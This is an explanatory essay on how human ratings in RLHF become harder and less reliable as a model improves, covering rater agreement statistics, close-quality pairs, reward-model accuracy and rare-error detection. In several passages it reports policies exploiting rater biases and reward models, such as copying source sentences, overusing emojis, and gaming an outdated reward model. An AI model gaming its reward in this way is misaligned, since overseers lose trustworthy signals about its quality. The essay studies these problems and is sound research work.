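# How the Difficulty of Human Judgment Shifts as an AI Model Improves in Training

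## How models are trained on human judgments, and what can change during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it where they can recognise a good output, such as a helpful reply or a fair summary, more easily than they can write a rule for one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method in its present form. By 2023, RLHF had become the main way of fine-tuning large language models before release. Developers now also have AI models do some of the rating. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments used to train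 the latest models.

Training on human judgments depends on people judging outputs well, and the outputs change as training goes on. Someone who could easily tell a good summary from a bad one in the first month may, in the sixth, have to choose between two good summaries, or between a good one and a subtly false one. Training records are not enough to determine whether human judgments get worse as a result.

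### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and the people who judge its outputs "raters". In an early experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model that was large for its day, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

The policy first wrote several summaries of the same text, and raters picked the best of four. (Most developers now show two answers at a time.) The researchers then fitted a reward model to those choices. A reward model is a second model that takes a text and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers that raters would favour. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

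P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million of these trials using at most 60,000 human labels. They needed a reward model because no team of raters could have judged every trial. They also penalized the policy for straying far from the original GPT-2, partly to keep it within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. Developers then sample new answers from the improved policy, ask raters to judge them, and repeat the steps, with each cycle called a round.

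### Why developers keep asking

A developer could collect every judgment before training. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this offline RLHF and distinguishes it from online RLHF, in which developers collect new judgments during training. Online feedback here means judgments of the current policy's outputs. It costs more, but developers use it because a reward model is less accurate on outputs unlike its training data.

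Training produces such outputs. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites early Anthropic experiments in which the trained policy was, on average, more than e^25 (roughly 70 billion) times as likely as the starting model to produce the answers it gave. A dataset sampled from the starting model would contain hardly any answers of that kind.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy in a commercial product, the chat characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on preference data up to September 2024 picked the answer that raters had preferred in 72.5% of pairs from the latest batch of that data. On the next three batches, collected between October and December, its accuracy was 56% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The first figure may be too high because the model had trained on data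 from that batch, but the later ones are poor. A reward model trained on all the data through December scored 74% on the December batch.

In the same project, the reward model for user traffic scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a live test with users, the measure of how deeply people engaged with the product fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the policy to produce answers the reward model could not score reliably, and they have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

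Fresh judgments do not always help. Ziegler and colleagues found that, with the same number of labels, raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on online feedback for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (their introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts). Online feedback made no difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vivid style. They also warn that chance variation between training runs might explain most of the gap in the summaries' automatic scores.

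Fully continuous collection also meant that some of a careless rater's labels had already gone into the reward model by the time anyone noticed the problem. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in batches, which is roughly what the industry does. Meta's developers collected 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023) and ran six rounds for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with new human preferences in each. Lambert describes a typical data vendor contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. This keeps the reward model current because raters always judge the newest outputs.

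### Measuring a rater

To score a rater, researchers need a gold label, which is the best available verdict on an output and may come from an automatic test, a known answer or a careful expert. Rater accuracy is the share of a rater's verdicts that match the gold label. When the rater accepts or rejects a single answer, accuracy does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the rater rejects.

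Suppose Ana checks 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. She accepts 76 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Her accuracy is 88% and her false alarm rate is only 5%, but her false approval rate, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 40%.

Gold labels are expensive, and for matters of taste they may not exist, so developers often use agreement instead, which is how often raters give the same verdict on the same item. Raw agreement, a simple percentage, is misleadingly high when raters give most items the same verdict, since two people who accept nearly everything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) defines kappa as (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means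 no better than chance.

Suppose a second rater, Ben, checks the same answers and also accepts 76 right ones and 8 wrong ones. If Ben makes exactly Ana's mistakes, they agree on all 100 answers and kappa is 1. If none of their mistakes overlap, they disagree on 24 answers and raw agreement is 76%. Kappa is then only about 0.11, because two people who each accept 84% of answers would agree 73% of the time by chance. Each rater is 88% accurate in both cases. A vote between Ana and Ben can't catch errors they share, so the low-agreement pair is arguably more useful, since a third opinion could catch many of their errors.

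Raters seem to share shortcuts. In the summarisation experiment, raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. The policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters were looking for copied text as a quick check that a summary was accurate. The check had some merit, since 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, but the researchers had meant to teach a different notion of quality. Raters who all relied on this check would have agreed closely with one another.

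Shared working conditions might have a similar effect. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate that if strain affected a fifth of all labels and moved each one's probability by 15 percentage points in the same direction, the whole dataset would shift by 3 points, however many labels the developer bought. This is a hypothesis, and they report no measurement of such a shift in RLHF data.

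Low agreement does not necessarily mean that the raters are bad. Ziegler and colleagues wrote their task themselves, yet they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four outputs, where guessing would give 25%. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new raters judging an existing set of preference pairs matched the original labels 59% of the time.

### Who or what changed?

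If a developer's raters agreed 75% of the time in the first round and 65% in the tenth, the drop would not show that people had become worse at judging the model, because almost everything else would have changed as well.

Training changes the model's outputs, and agreement between raters depends heavily on which outputs they are comparing. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts agreed substantially more when comparing three systems of clearly different quality than when comparing six, several of which were close in quality. The prompts can change too. Meta's developers made theirs more complex as Llama 3 improved, to target its remaining weaknesses. The raters in the tenth round may also be different people from those in the first, or the same people with more practice and different standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found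 that voters on one public voting site became harsher over time towards models that had not changed.

A change of raters can also hide a real change in the model. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews, scored by human reviewers between March and August 2026. Average scores barely changed over that period. But a second reviewer had joined in May and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches. After adjusting for this difference, they found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

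The clean way to separate these causes is a crossed design. Early and late raters both judge outputs from the early and the late policy, on the same prompts, without knowing which policy wrote what. Ordinary training records contain only early raters on early outputs and late raters on late outputs. The two missing combinations carry the information, as these invented accuracy figures show:

| Who judges what | If the outputs became harder to judge | If the raters became worse |
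|---|---|---|
| Early raters, early outputs | 80% | 80% |
| Early raters, late outputs | 70% | 80% |
| Late raters, early outputs | 80% | 70% |
| Late raters, late outputs | 70% | 70% |

The first and last rows are the same in both columns, so a developer who has only those rows cannot tell the explanations apart. A real result could also be a mixture of the two. For example, late raters might do better than early ones only on late outputs, because they have learned what the policy tends to produce.

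A developer can easily have later raters judge early outputs by saving some and mixing them into later rounds. Having early raters judge late outputs is harder, because those outputs do not exist yet, and by the time they do, the raters have gained experience. Newly recruited raters trained on the original instructions are probably the best substitute. Holding the prompts fixed is also a problem, since first-round prompts may be too easy to reveal what makes the late policy hard to judge. Running the comparison on both old and new prompts would address this. Each group also needs a fair number of raters. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters scored eight systems on the same 290 items, and they disagreed so much about which systems were better that no system's lead could be distinguished from chance.

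Several studies have used part of the design. Zhang and Esposito had one reviewer score in every batch and another score alongside from May. The overlap isolates differences between the two, but if both reviewers had grown stricter together, the agent would have appeared to get worse. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. After the first wave they tuned the system to those ratings, and its later ideas appeared to be better. The gain disappeared once they subtracted the change in ratings of the repeated idea, although that change was itself small and uncertain (0.44 points on a ten-point scale, with a confidence interval that included zero).

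A third approach is to use a fixed judge as a reference. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) compares human reviews of machine-learning papers from 2018 to 2025 with reviews of the same papers that one family of AI models wrote within a few months, using a single prompt. The human reviewers' preference for elaborate vocabulary disappeared over those years while the models' preference held steady, which suggests that the reviewers changed, not just the papers. This inference assumes that changes in the papers would move human and AI scores in the same direction.

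None of these studies filled in all four rows for a policy in RLHF training. Outsiders would struggle to do so because, as Lambert notes, no open model as of 2026 had been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Most of the evidence therefore bears on one possible cause at a time.

There are five such causes. The two answers a rater compares can become so close in quality that the rater has little basis for choosing between them. Errors can become rarer and smaller, so the rater must read more sound material to find each one. Answers can become more persuasive without becoming more correct. The work can start to require expertise the rater doesn't have. Finally, the raters can change, as people join, leave, tire, learn the task or raise their standards.

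## Closer pairs: when both answers are good

As training makes bad answers rarer, the quality gap (the difference in true quality between the two outputs being compared) tends to shrink. Raters will then disagree more and pick the worse answer more often, even if they haven't changed. Of the five possible causes, this one has the clearest evidence in developers' records. It is also the least alarming in one respect, because picking the worse of two nearly equal answers usually does little harm. The harm is greater when raters share a bias or when a developer depends on many small improvements.

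### How a small gap produces disagreement

Developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit reward models, but it is at bottom a claim about raters. With a true quality gap of d in place of the difference in scores, a rater picks the better answer with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Two raters who judge independently agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)².

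A developer can make up for unreliable raters by taking a majority vote. If each of n raters independently picks the better answer with probability p, that answer receives np votes on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the average must be about 1.645 standard deviations above half the votes, which gives n ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

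| Quality gap d | A rater picks the better answer | Two raters agree | Votes for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | about 42 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | about 270 |

The 3 in the first row comes from an exact calculation because the approximation is poor for so few votes. For small gaps, p exceeds one half by roughly d/4, so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed.

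As the gap between two answers narrows, agreement between raters approaches chance before accuracy does. When the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, a rater's chance of picking the better answer falls from 62% to 55%, but agreement only falls from 53% to 50%. By the same approximation, a developer would need two people's verdicts on about 750 pairs to distinguish 53% agreement from chance. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of raters' accuracy late in training, when many pairs are close.

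The formula fits real choices fairly well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early chat assistant on crowdworkers' choices. The researchers grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their reward-model scores and counted how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring one. When the reward model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the results closely matched the formula. The fit was slightly worse when the training data also included comparisons about harmful answers, and the scores became less reliable at the high end, where a well-trained policy's answers fall.

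The formula applies less clearly to near-ties, because it assumes that each answer has a fixed quality, which raters perceive with some random error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) disputes that assumption for some ratings. A person may have a stable preference between two answers, a weak one that depends on how they are asked, or none at all, and the interface will record a choice in every case. Where there is no preference, the 270 votes in the table would not establish which answer is better.

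*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, retested ten participants after three days on the same pairs of answers, without showing them their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If the inconsistency were pure random error, each choice would match the person's underlying preference about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. "Slightly better" verdicts were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one answer was judged "much better."

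Ten people is a small sample, but asking the same person twice separates noise from taste, which measuring agreement between people can't do. Two people may disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, whereas someone who reverses their own judgment after three days probably had no firm preference.

### What a wrong choice costs

When two answers differ in quality by d, a rater picks the worse one with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss in quality is (1 − p) × d. This is 0.24 at a gap of 2, 0.27 at 1, 0.19 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.2. The loss peaks at a gap of about 1.3, because raters make fewer mistakes at larger gaps and lose less quality per mistake at smaller ones.

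The benefit of asking a rater at all shrinks even faster. Compared with tossing a coin, one rater's vote raises expected quality by 0.23 at a gap of 1 but by only 0.01 at a gap of 0.2. A developer who pays the same price for every comparison therefore gets much less from close pairs, even if the raters are just as careful.

Training can also tolerate more mistakes than the table suggests. It takes 270 votes to settle one particular pair, but a developer rarely needs to do that. A reward model learns from patterns across many thousands of pairs, and random mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel.

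Mistakes that raters share don't cancel out when their votes are combined, and they matter most when the gap in quality is small. Suppose raters favor longer answers by an amount worth 0.3 on the quality scale, and the longer answer is the worse one. At a gap of 2, raters pick the better answer 85% of the time instead of 88%. At a gap of 0.2, the bias outweighs the difference in quality, and they pick the better answer only 48% of the time. More votes would then make a wrong majority more likely. As pairs get closer, the same bias decides more of the labels, and a policy trained on those labels can learn to exploit it.

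Nie and colleagues guarded against this while developing Meta's chat characters by filtering out pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't mistake these features for quality. Emoji use still spiked in versions 11 and 12, and they brought it down by changing the instructions to raters and the mix of training data. The raters may not have been to blame. When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model in a separate test, the policy still went from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps, because it imitated earlier messages in the conversation.

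Small gaps also matter when they add up. Before the public launch, raters compared each new version of the chat characters with the previous one, and the new version won only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Yet between versions 3 and 7, the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% to 46.2%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this is a gain of 0.36 over four updates, or about 0.09 per update, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.3% against the previous version. The two sets of results are therefore roughly consistent, and they show real progress in steps too small to notice in a single comparison. By the formula above, raters would need to make about 1,300 comparisons for an advantage of that size to produce a majority 95% of the time.

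An average gap can also make differences seem too small to judge when some are large. If a new policy scores the same as the old one on 95 prompts out of 100 and 4 points higher on the other five, the average gap is only 0.2, but raters would pick the better answer 98% of the time on those five.

Two answers that a rater judges "about the same" may not be equally good. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken web addresses. A rater who doesn't click the link may see little difference between two answers when one is much better.

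### Signs of shrinking gaps in training records

Meta's account of how it trained its 2023 chat model, *Llama 2*, contains the fullest record of how ratings change during training. Raters wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose one, and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Over 14 weeks, which produced 1,418,091 comparisons, the share of ratings in the bottom category rose sharply, while the share of "significantly better" fell. Meta attributed this to the model's improvement, which left raters to choose between two equally good answers.

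This is plausible, but other things changed too. Meta kept adding raters, and the weekly total grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons. The average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average example, which includes the preceding conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008. Raters also wrote harder prompts over time, as Meta had instructed.

The bottom category makes these explanations hard to separate, because raters might choose it either when they think the answers are equally good or when they can't tell which is better. Longer conversations about harder subjects would lead raters to choose it more often for the second reason, even if the quality gap had stayed the same. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell" would have helped distinguish the two.

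As a model improves, the gaps in quality between its answers shrink only if quality also becomes less spread out. The gaps would stay the same if training raised the quality of every answer by the same amount. If quality follows a bell curve, the average gap between two random answers is about 1.13 standard deviations, so halving the standard deviation halves the average gap.

Meta's developers observed two changes that would reduce the spread. Training progressively removed the worst answers, and it made answers to factual questions more alike. To test the second change, the developers sampled 25 answers to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). At higher temperatures, the trained model still produced varied poems but gave much the same answer to a factual question each time. Two nearly identical answers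 are a near-tie whatever their quality, and if both contain the same factual error, choosing between them can't correct it.

Comparisons between finished models show the same pattern. Three raters scored each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, for more than 4,000 prompts, and the developers measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models the raters were comparing. Agreement was higher when one model won much more often than the other, and lower when the two were evenly matched, as with Meta's largest chat model and ChatGPT, where Meta's model won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%. These comparisons are better evidence than the weekly ratings about the effect of the quality gap on agreement, because they don't compare early months with late ones.

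When raters judged single answers for safety instead of comparing two, their agreement averaged 0.92 for Meta's own chat models and was lower for models that broke the safety rules more often. As a model improves, a developer could therefore see agreement fall on comparisons and rise on safety checks, even if the raters stay the same.

Anthropic's 2022 project found a similar pattern with a different method. Bai and colleagues had three sets of helpfulness comparisons. The first came from the starting model, the second from a system that wrote several answers (usually 16) and kept the one its reward model scored highest, and the third from policies that the researchers updated roughly weekly over about five weeks. One final reward model, trained on all three sets, predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the first set, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. If its scores had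 been perfect, these figures would correspond to typical gaps between the two answers of about 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71.

Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. They also suggested that a reward model might do worse on good answers because recognising fine differences between sophisticated answers may require a more capable model, and because there were fewer such answers to learn from. The third set was the smallest, with 22,000 comparisons against 44,000 in the first and 52,000 in the second. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, but the researchers thought its quality had probably improved, which would have raised accuracy.

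The closer comparisons were still worth collecting. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first set and another on the same number drawn evenly from all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Harder comparisons can improve a policy more than easy ones if they concern the kind of answer the policy now gives.

A more direct measurement would be how often raters agreed with one another in each round of training, on pairs from the current policy. Such figures are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. Published records mostly show how strongly raters preferred their choice, or how well a reward model predicted it.

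### What reward-model accuracy shows about raters

Low accuracy can mean that the reward model is bad, that the raters are inconsistent, or that the answers are unlike its training data. Meta's results for Llama 2 show how strongly the figure depends on the pairs. The reward model here is the one Meta trained mainly to judge helpfulness:

| How raters described their choice | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Accuracy on safety pairs |
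|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 89.9% |
| Better | 67.5% | 73.2% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 54.5% |

The overall averages were 63.2% and 62.8%, so close pairs must have made up much of the test data. The developers also report that human raters agreed more often on the distinct pairs than on the similar ones.

Even a perfect reward model would score badly on the bottom row, because raters there pick the better answer only 55% of the time, and the model would match them only that often. A mediocre model can get the same score on easier pairs. If it finds the better answer 60% of the time and raters do so 75% of the time, with independent mistakes, the two will match in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of cases. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the model is excellent and the raters unreliable, or the model is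 weak and the raters decent.

A perfect model would also match a rater more often than a second rater would. At a gap of 1, it would match 73% of one rater's choices, while two raters would agree on 61%. Bai and colleagues found something like this on about 320 pairs. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. They agreed slightly more often with a reward model trained on crowdworkers' choices, probably because the model had averaged out some of the individual crowdworkers' mistakes. When a reward model matches raters about as often as they match one another, its low accuracy is only weak evidence that the model or the raters are poor judges.

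An out-of-date reward model can make raters look worse than they are. In the chat-character project, Meta's raters judged finished conversations and also chatted with the characters themselves, choosing between two replies at each turn. On these live chats, the September 2024 reward model predicted 61% of choices in its own latest batch and 50%, 50% and 51% in the next three. Those later results alone would suggest that the raters were guessing. But a model trained on all the data through December predicted 67% of the December batch's choices, which would be impossible if the choices were random, unless the model had memorised them.

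Nie and colleagues also found that accuracy on the newest batch did not decline. Successive reward models scored 61%, 64%, 63% and 67% on the newest live chats, and 73%, 72%, 73% and 74% on the finished conversations. Each model had trained on data from its test batch, but this was true of all four. Raters' choices seem to have stayed about as predictable over those months, and the older reward models seem to have failed because the answers had changed. Four batches in one autumn are too few to rule out a slower decline.

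A policy that stops improving is not good evidence about raters either. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of training, using a large, fixed reward model in place of human raters and training a much smaller one on its judgments. Gains tapered off after about three rounds for most of the methods tested. Because the large model was fixed, fatigue, turnover and changing standards could not have affected its judgments, so something else caused the plateau.

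The simulation supports keeping old comparisons. Reward models trained on data from all rounds gave better results than models trained on only the latest round or on a fixed-size sample from every round. The small reward model also came to agree more closely with the large one, although after four rounds the policy could still exploit some remaining differences. Wolf and colleagues used small models and no people, so their results don't show how human raters handle close pairs.

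### Remedies and what they distort

Developers can record how strongly a rater prefers an answer and use that in training. For Llama 2, Meta did this by adding a margin to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, and the margin m depends on the rating. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the bottom category. Without a margin, a lead of 3 points for the chosen answer gives a loss of only 0.05, so training does little to increase the lead. With a margin of 3, the same lead gives a loss of 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.05 only when the lead reaches 6 points.

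The benefits were small. The large margin raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% and average accuracy from 62.5% to 62.9%, while accuracy in the bottom category fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. A version with smaller margins, between 0 and 1, had a slightly higher average accuracy of 63.0%. Both versions pushed scores towards the extremes, so a lead of 3 points no longer meant that about 95% of raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Meta's developers warned that this could disrupt reinforcement learning, which is sensitive to the distribution of scores. They dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less once they had more data.

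*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* handles close pairs differently. Raters again used four levels of preference, but training used only the pairs in the top two. In 2022, Anthropic had excluded only comparisons with the weakest possible preference. Filtering keeps many near-random judgments out of the reward model's training data, but it also hides how hard close pairs are to judge.

Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 pairs are clear in the first round and only 200 in the tenth, and that in both rounds raters are right on 85% of clear pairs and 58% of close ones. Their overall accuracy falls from 74% to 63%. If the developer discards the close pairs, accuracy is 85% in both rounds and nothing seems to have changed, although the tenth round needs three times as many pairs to produce the same number of usable comparisons. The share of discarded pairs is therefore worth recording in every round, because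 it would show that the pairs had become harder, though not why.

Discarding near-ties also loses information. Each vote gives more information about the size of the gap when the outcome is uncertain, so with 100 votes a developer can estimate a gap close to zero with a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for a gap of 2. If raters split evenly between a long answer and a short one, the split is evidence that length didn't matter on that prompt. A reward model that only sees clear wins has less chance to learn this. Training it to give tied answers similar scores would keep the evidence, provided the raters thought the answers were equal and weren't just unsure.

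Late in training, the clear preferences that survive filtering may often come from pairs in which one answer went badly wrong. A reward model trained on such pairs would become good at recognising failures but learn little about the difference between a good answer and an excellent one. Filtering by strength of preference also keeps every pair that a rater judged confidently but wrongly.

Harder prompts can widen the gap between answers, because the policy will sometimes fail on them. Meta used this approach for both Llama 2 and Llama 3. For Llama 2, reward-model scores for answers to each new batch of prompts fell over time, which suggests that the prompts were getting harder. Near-ties still became more common, either because the harder prompts weren't enough to offset the model's improvement or because they made more raters unsure.

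Nie and colleagues found that difficulty is hard to measure. When they selected prompts whose answers had low average scores, they got about four times too many role-play and romance prompts, because the scores partly reflected style and conversation length. They instead chose prompts whose answers varied widely in score, and used them for reinforcement learning. A developer could choose pairs for human raters in the same way, but the raters would then see only differences that the reward model can detect, and human judgment is most needed for the ones it can't.

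Another option is to take the two answers from different models. Meta paired different variants of its model for Llama 2, and for Llama 3 it paired models trained on different data or by different methods. Anthropic gave crowdworkers several versions of its policy at once, partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a single policy's answers less varied. Using different models should widen the gap between the answers and make raters' choices more reliable. But if the gap is wide because one of the models is weaker, raters will spend their time rejecting mistakes that the current policy no longer makes. The policy would then learn little from the comparisons, even if the raters' accuracy was high.

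Meta also had raters improve some of the chosen answers for Llama 3, either by editing them directly or by telling the model what to change. It then trained the reward model to rank the edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. This gives the reward model a difference in quality to learn from even when the policy's own answers are equally good, but only if the edit is an improvement, which becomes less certain as the policy gets better. When Llama 2's developers checked 180 examples, they found that even that earlier model's answers were often as good as those human annotators had written. Another rater could test whether an edit helped by comparing the edited answer with the original without knowing which was which.

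The last remedy is to collect more votes on each pair. Nie and colleagues had three raters judge the same pairs of chat replies. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, with one of the three labels picked at random. On unanimous test pairs, the two models were 70.9% and 71.0% accurate. For a second type of reward model, which reads both replies together, the figures were 72.9% and 72.5%. Extra votes therefore did little for training, at least for a matter of taste such as whether a reply is engaging. The researchers caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

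Extra votes made a much bigger difference to the test. The reward model trained on unanimous pairs scored 59.0% against single random labels, the same as a baseline without this training. Against unanimous labels, it scored 70.9% and the baseline scored 66.8%. A developer who tested only against single labels would have concluded that the training achieved nothing. This makes a strong case for collecting extra votes for test pairs and single votes for training pairs.

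Unanimity is still an imperfect gold label. Raters agree more often on easier pairs, so a test built from unanimous pairs will tend to leave out the close ones that become common late in training. Raters also sometimes agree by chance. At a quality gap of 0.2, three independent raters will all choose the same answer 26% of the time, and about 35% of those unanimous choices will be the worse answer.

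## Rarer and smaller errors

Besides comparing answers, raters judge single answers, accepting those that seem right and rejecting the rest. As the policy improves, fewer answers are wrong. A rater whose skill stays the same will then be right more often overall, but most of the answers they reject may be correct.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a rater catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of correct ones. The rater checks 1,000 answers early in training, when 30% are wrong, and another 1,000 late in training, when 3% are wrong.

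| | 30% wrong | 3% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 240 | 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected | 70 | 97 |
| Right answers accepted | 630 | 873 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 77% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 90% |

Accuracy rises because this rater judges right answers more accurately than wrong ones, and more of the answers are now right. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be 70% accurate early in training and 97% accurate later, which is higher than the careful rater's accuracy.

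Accepted answers become more trustworthy. About 9% are wrong in the early batch and under 1% in the late one, so a developer who only wants a collection of good answers has little to worry about. Penalising rejected answers in training is a problem, because 97 of the 121 penalties would fall on good answers. A reward model can average out many random false alarms, but not those with a shared cause, such as a dislike of unfamiliar terms.

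Having a second rater check the rejected answers would help. If that rater is equally skilled and makes independent mistakes, both raters will reject about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so 66% of the joint rejections are correct. This takes only 121 extra checks, but 11 wrong answers get through instead of 6.

Agreement figures are even easier to misread. For two such raters with independent mistakes, raw agreement rises from 78% to 82% between the two batches, while Cohen's kappa falls from 0.48 to 0.13. The general formula is

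κ = q(1 − q)(h − f)² / [r(1 − r)]

where q is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the share of wrong answers each rater catches, f is the false alarm rate, and r = qh + (1 − q)f is the share each rater rejects. As q approaches zero, so does the top of the fraction. The bottom doesn't, because the raters go on rejecting a tenth of the right answers, and they rarely pick the same ones.

James calls the mismatch between kappa and raw agreement the "kappa paradox" and notes that some researchers report another statistic, Gwet's AC1, alongside kappa when one label dominates. For these two raters, AC1 rises from 0.61 to 0.77. A developer could therefore report that agreement had improved or collapsed, depending on the statistic, even though the raters hadn't changed.

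Comparing agreement across rounds only makes sense if the share of wrong answers is about the same in each. It is better to estimate the false approval rate and the false alarm rate separately against gold labels. Late in training, estimating the false approval rate takes many more labels because wrong answers are rarer. Estimating a false approval rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 wrong answers. To find that many, a developer would need gold labels for about 820 outputs when 30% are wrong, and for about 8,200 when 3% are.

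### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

So far the rater's skill has been constant. Experiments on visual search suggest that people's behaviour changes too.

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked untrained people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. (Wolfe's own later account, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, says 2% of images contained a target in the second case, instead of 1%.)

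It also seems to affect experts doing their real jobs. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a study that slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in their workload from about 0.3% to only 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

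How often each type of target appears may matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A policy that is wrong 3% of the time might make dozens of different kinds of mistake, each extremely rare.

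Two things could be going wrong. People may have become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or they may demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures:

sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

criterion: c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A person with a higher criterion reports fewer targets, so they miss more of them but raise fewer false alarms.

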